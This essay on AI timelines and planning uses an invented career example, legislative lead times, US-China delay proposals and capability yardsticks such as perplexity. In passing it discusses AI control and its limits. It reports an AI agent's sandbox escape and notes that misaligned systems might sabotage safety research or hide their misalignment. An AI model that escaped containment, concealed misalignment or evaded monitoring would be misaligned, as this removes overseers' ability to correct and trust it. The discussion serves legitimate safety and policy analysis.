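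If this works, much safety research could happen very late. Suppose AI lets researchers work 20 times as fast during the last six months before a company finishes a dangerous system. In those months they would do work that would previously have taken ten years. Someone who had assumed that all the important work would be done by then would have badly misjudged when she had the most influence.

But the same AI would speed up the work of making AI more powerful. If both kinds of research went 20 times as fast, safety research would be no further along when the more powerful system was finished than it would have been without the help. The late opportunity is valuable mainly if companies give safety a larger share of the AI labour or slow down the other research. Researchers would also need a way to check the results, since a misaligned system might produce convincing but deliberately flawed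 safety research.

Public attention may also come late. One argument in the debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil is that "if we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." A government that acted after AI had visibly changed daily life might have far more support and keep its policy in place for longer. Yudkowsky cites the pandemic as a reason not to rely on this. Covid frightened nearly everyone, yet regulators still moved slowly, and rich countries did not hurry to build more vaccine factories once they had most of the doses they needed.

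In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that people cannot leave every problem for aligned superintelligence to solve, partly because some problems arise before such help is available. For others, the opportunity to act ends early, even if the problem becomes serious only much later.

An agreement to share power might have such a window. Suppose two countries each think they have an even chance of dominating the world through AI. Both might prefer a guaranteed half of the benefits to a coin flip for all of them. Once one of them is 95 percent sure of winning, it has much less reason to sign. Superintelligence could perhaps draft a better treaty than today's diplomats could, but by then the stronger country might not want one.

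The option of slowing down later could disappear in a similar way. Christiano argues that AI companies should pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Without that protection, China could steal a superintelligent system partway through its development. American companies might then feel unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. So a pause in 2028 might depend on security work done in 2027.

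Early and late opportunities can exist together because they involve different actions. There would be less reason to rely on the late ones if AI turned out to speed up safety research much less than the rest of AI research, or if a serious accident alarmed the public but led to no new laws. MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim about early windows would look weaker if a country with a clear lead in AI still agreed to binding limits on how it could use that lead.

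## How the order of events changes a plan

A plan's latest start date is the point of no return minus the plan's lead time, which is the time between starting the plan and its first useful effect. If people will lose most of their influence at the start of 2035 and a doctorate takes six years, a 24-year-old has to begin it by the start of 2029. But she doesn't know when AI will transform the economy, or how long before or after that the point of no return will come, so she has a range of possible latest start dates and can only estimate the chance that she is early enough.

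In this example, which uses invented numbers, a planner would start at the beginning of 2027. She expects explosive growth in 5, 10 or 20 years, with probabilities of 30, 40 and 30 percent. She gives a 50 percent chance that the point of no return comes five years before explosive growth, a 20 percent chance that it comes at the same time, and a 30 percent chance that it comes three years later. The table lists her latest start dates.

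| Point of no return | Growth in 2032 (30%) | Growth in 2037 (40%) | Growth in 2047 (30%) | Chance that starting in 2027 is early enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five years before growth (50%) | 2021 | 2026 | 2036 | 30% |
| Same time as growth (20%) | 2026 | 2031 | 2041 | 70% |
| Three years after growth (30%) | 2029 | 2034 | 2044 | 100% |

If she took the growth forecast as her deadline, she would use only the middle row and put her chance of finishing in time at 70 percent. Weighting all three rows gives

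0.5 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.59

or 59 percent. In this example, the order of events matters as much as the date of the transformation. Moving 10 points of probability from the bottom row to the top lowers her chance by 7 points, and so does moving 10 points from growth in 2047 to growth in 2032.

The calculation assumes that the order doesn't depend on the date, but it probably does. If growth arrives as early as 2032, it will probably be because AI has greatly sped up AI research, which also makes an early point of no return more likely. If growth in 2032 left only a 10 percent chance of a late point of no return, instead of 30 percent, her chance of finishing in time would be 53 percent.

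### Deadlines that are not all-or-nothing

So far, finishing a day before the point of no return counts as complete success and finishing a day after it as complete failure, so a small change in timing can change the result a lot. If she could finish the doctorate in slightly under five years, her chance of success would rise from 59 to 85 percent, because she would finish just before a point of no return in 2032.

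It makes more sense to count the useful years she would have. If she takes the job, she works from 2027 until the point of no return, an average of 9.9 years across the nine cases, while the doctorate delays her start until 2033 and leaves her an average of 5.1. The doctorate is therefore the better choice only if it makes her about twice as productive. It would have to make her 2.4 times as productive if she were certain of an early point of no return, and 1.7 times if she were certain of a late one. The order of events still matters, but much less than the jump from 30 to 100 percent in the table suggests.

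If her influence instead fades gradually, halving every *h* years as in the earlier illustration, a plan that starts to pay off after *L* years has to be

2^(*L*/*h*)

times as productive as one that pays off immediately. For a six-year doctorate, that is 4 times if influence halves every three years, and about 1.5 times if it halves every ten.

Doctoral students also do useful research before they graduate, so the real lead time may be two or three years. If AI progress sped up sharply in 2028, she could also leave for a job, having lost a year or two instead of six. But she would need to decide in advance what would make her leave, since it is easy to explain away a warning sign halfway through a thesis.

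### Which date each decision needs

Governments planning taxes, pensions and labour policy mostly need forecasts of observed growth, because they cannot spend income that nobody has earned yet. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario, the US government pays every citizen a dividend linked to the supply of computing power. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the dividend rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. If a government promised such payments as soon as AI was capable enough to transform the economy, but the growth took another ten years to arrive, it would have to borrow enormous sums. National figures are more useful to these governments than GWP, and a treasury that relies on taxing wages should also watch labour's share of income. A legislature could set a growth threshold in law years beforehand,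 so that payments began once growth passed it.

Company safety rules should depend on what a model can do. Some developers' safety frameworks specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that could help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A developer might test for this by asking novices to carry out a simulated version of the main steps, some with the model and some without, and comparing how often each group succeeds. If the model helps too much, the rule should apply regardless of how fast the world economy is growing.

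Safety researchers also need capability forecasts, because a method can stop working once AI becomes capable enough. Plan A relies for years on "control", keeping AI systems in secure data centres and watching everything they do so that even a misaligned system could do little harm. According to Astral Codex Ten, this should work for systems at the level of the best human experts, but not for superintelligence. Researchers developing control methods should therefore aim to have them ready before expert-level systems arrive, and should not expect them to keep working once AI becomes superintelligent.

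The point of no return is the right date to plan around for careers, grants and laws meant to reduce catastrophic risk. Laws can take a long time to come into force even after a legislature passes them. New York's legislature approved the RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of the most capable models, in June 2025. The governor signed it that December with changes still to come (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). She signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, about 18 months after the vote (Davis Polk (2026)).

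Illinois's legislature sent SB 315 to the governor in June 2026, and the law takes effect on the same day as New York's. But large developers' duties to have a safety framework and independent audits begin only in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). That is again about 18 months after the legislature finished. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, only three months after the governor signed it.

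None of these periods includes the time it takes to draft a bill and win votes for it. Suppose the point of no return comes at the start of 2030, and a law takes a year to draft and pass and another 18 months to take effect. Its supporters would have to begin by the middle of 2027, and that would leave no room for delay.

Treaties also need equipment to check compliance. Astral Codex Ten reports that the technology for the United States and China to monitor each other's data centres would take one or two years to prepare. In July 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, according to Rodriguez and Cox. To have the equipment ready by then, engineers would have to start by the end of 2026 if it takes two years, or by the end of 2027 if it takes one. Kokotajlo recommends this work to people who understand hardware, and the choice between a job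 and a doctorate looks much easier for them than for the 24-year-old.

### What to watch besides growth

If growth is a late signal, planners need earlier ones. In the essay on growth as a metric, Kokotajlo proposed looking for five features in the "crucial period", the time leading up to the first major potential point of no return caused by AI. The more of these features the period had, the slower he would call the takeoff, regardless of growth.

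One event that could change a plan is a warning shot, meaning a failure small enough to learn from. There was arguably one in September 2026, when an AI agent escaped from a sandbox (an isolated test environment) at OpenAI. The company says it then paused training and testing of its most capable models. If companies reported fewer incidents next year, their models might be safer or might be better at hiding problems. Kokotajlo says in the interview that a misaligned system that understood its situation might conceal its misalignment until it no longer needed to.

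He also looks for variety among AI systems, because a flaw in one is less likely to affect all the others if they differ. Counting products would exaggerate the variety, since many could be fine-tuned copies of the same pretrained model.

Another feature is widespread awareness of the risk. Polls can measure concern, but concern does not necessarily lead to useful action. Axios' *First look* (2026), a report on the launch of Plan A, lists a gridlocked Congress and tensions with China among the obstacles. A commenter on the plan's announcement doubted that politicians would connect the two issues, and thought alarmed voters might reward whoever offered the simplest remedy, such as taking over the AI companies.

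The number of leading projects is harder to interpret. Outsiders mostly see released models, so several companies could look equally advanced while one had a much better system in private. The safest number is also unclear. A company with a long lead could stop without anyone else's agreement, but it could also gain a dangerous amount of power. If ten companies were equally advanced, no single one could easily take control, but slowing down would require all ten to agree.

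The last feature he describes is "craziness", meaning that many important things happen fast and the world no longer resembles the one people planned for. Wars and financial crises can produce the same impression without AI. People also get used to strange events, so they may not notice how much has changed.

The five features are a better guide to how well placed people are to respond than to how long they have left. The crucial period is also defined by how it ends, so nobody can be sure that they are in it. Someone deciding whether to leave a doctorate would need an indicator closer to the cause.

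Measures of AI progress are one possible early signal, since some of them accelerated well before economic growth did. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four capability measures and tested which best predicted data left out of the fitting. By April 2026, three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by models trained to reason through problems at length.

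Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that no such measure has a true scale. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature, but an extra point on a test may represent a small improvement at one level and a huge one at another. Suppose the longest task that AI can complete takes a person one hour this year, then two, four and eight hours in the next three years. Progress is accelerating if measured in hours but steady if measured in doublings. An apparent acceleration could therefore come from the choice of scale.

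Measures of research speed avoid some of this problem because they can use ordinary units, such as how many months of progress at the old pace are now made in one month. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed is therefore more useful to a planner than another test score. But outsiders depend on the companies for the data, and a company in a race has reasons to hide both good and bad results.

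In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) plans to track in 2027 what share of the work of developing new models AI does and whether people are getting better at monitoring these systems. The share could be misleading if AI did 95 percent of the work and people were still slow at the rest. But if AI did more of the research while monitoring got worse, the 24-year-old would have a good reason to reconsider her doctorate, even if the world economy were growing at 3 percent.

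### Moving the date

The calculations so far treat the point of no return as fixed, but governments and companies might be able to move it. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a "Plan A" in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios that the final stage of development should take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

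Under the plan, the two countries would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, trace existing ones and move them into data centres that each side could inspect. They would then raise a shared limit on AI capability until the pause in the mid-2030s. Because the economy would grow explosively during the pause, Plan A would change the order of events as well as the dates. The transformation is meant to come before the point of no return, if there is one.

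A delay could make things worse if the agreement behind it collapsed. The world would have more computing power than when the delay began, perhaps 10 or 100 times as much, so a renewed race would go faster and leave less time to react. To make the progress reversible, Kokotajlo proposes that both sides accept the destruction of data centres built under the deal if it breaks down, but governments would have to carry this out when they trusted each other least.

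Even a successful agreement could not hold indefinitely. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author wrote some of Plan A's text, points out that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Plan A expects inspectors to miss about 1.5 percent of existing chips, and calculates that a secret project using those chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms would keep improving until someone could train a dangerous system on equipment too small to find.

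The last problem is the most disputed. In a LessWrong discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one participant argued that researchers would probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted limits on what researchers could tell each other. Another replied that around 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on a lot of computing power. A co-author of the plan said it already includes substantial efforts to slow algorithmic progress, and that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. If the first participant is right, controlling chips would delay superhuman AI by much less than ten years.

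Others want a longer delay. The scenario's "Plan S" is a shutdown that some people hope would last more than 25 years, and a contributor to the project thinks that restricting the supply of chips could often cause a delay of 15 to 30 years by itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the computation used in training, track chips and ban research that advances towards superintelligence. The limits would have no set end date and would remain until development could proceed safely.

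Plan A estimates a 5 to 20 percent chance that governments will adopt its proposal or something like it, and Kokotajlo thinks there would be about a 15 percent chance of catastrophe even then. This limits how much a person should rely on the delay. In the invented example, even if adoption guaranteed that the 24-year-old finished in time, the possibility of adoption would raise her chance of finishing in time from 59 percent to between 61 and 67 percent. The delay matters far more to someone who could make adoption more likely. Kokotajlo also suggests smaller steps that one country could take alone, such as requiring companies to use 80 percent of their computing power for customers and 20 percent for research.

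AI companies have begun to propose limits too. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, calls for evolving limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. The education researcher Downes (2026), in a piece with the same title, dismissed this as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

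OpenAI's proposed limit on capability would move over time, but this is not a fatal flaw, since Plan A's limit also rises. A more serious problem is that OpenAI does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored the limit, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Until someone settles these questions, planners have no reason to expect the proposal to delay the point of no return.

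OpenAI does suggest a yardstick. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, then

perplexity = e^(average of −ln *p*)

A model that always gave the right word a one in eight chance would have a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the pretraining loss, so a limit on one also limits the other.

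Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied within two weeks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed shared measures but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The main one is that loss does not measure what a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve problems and write code. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.

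Kaplan also thinks that companies could easily change their training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit that covered only pretraining would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misalignment. He would add measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. The last two are closer to what planners need, because they concern whether people can still see and control what is happening.

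Loss may still be useful as one measure among several, and Mowshowitz (2026) considers it a good candidate for that in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. He quotes a METR employee who thinks loss is a much better measure than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

### The cost of acting too early

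Acting early also has drawbacks, since rules written in a hurry can be bad. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in 2025, she complained that the bill as drafted would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amended version follows California's law more closely.

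Lobbying may have contributed to the rewrite as much as poor drafting did, since the New York Law Journal (2025) reports that pressure from technology companies led Hochul to soften the legislature's approach. Legislators rewrote the law nine months before any company had to obey it. If they had waited for an emergency and made the rules effective at once, they would not have had time to correct them first.

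Delaying AI does much more harm than rewriting a bill does. Astral Codex Ten accepts that holding back technology usually causes preventable poverty and death, but argues that Plan A would still bring faster growth than most optimists expect. That defence works only if AI is about to become extremely powerful. Astral Codex Ten readers suggested that progress might be slower than the plan assumes, and one pointed out that the slowdown would then postpone useful inventions for no reason.

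A delay also leaves people exposed for longer to dangers that AI might help them prevent, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Ord's estimates, described earlier, imply a roughly 0.7 percent risk per decade of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. By that measure alone, a ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI by more than 0.7 percentage points. A full comparison would also include the people who died of diseases that AI could have cured sooner.

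For an individual, the main loss is long-term work that never gets done. In the invented example, if the doctorate made the 24-year-old three times as productive, it would be worth about 15 years of ordinary work, compared with 9.9 from the job, despite a 41 percent chance of finishing too late. Almost three-quarters of that value comes from the cases in which growth arrives in 2047. If everyone planned only for short timelines, nobody would be ready for those cases.

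If the doctorate only doubled her productivity, the two options would be almost equal. She might reasonably think a year's work is worth more when time is short, perhaps because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then. If she valued it just 15 percent more in the 2032 and 2037 cases than in the 2047 ones, the job would be the better option.
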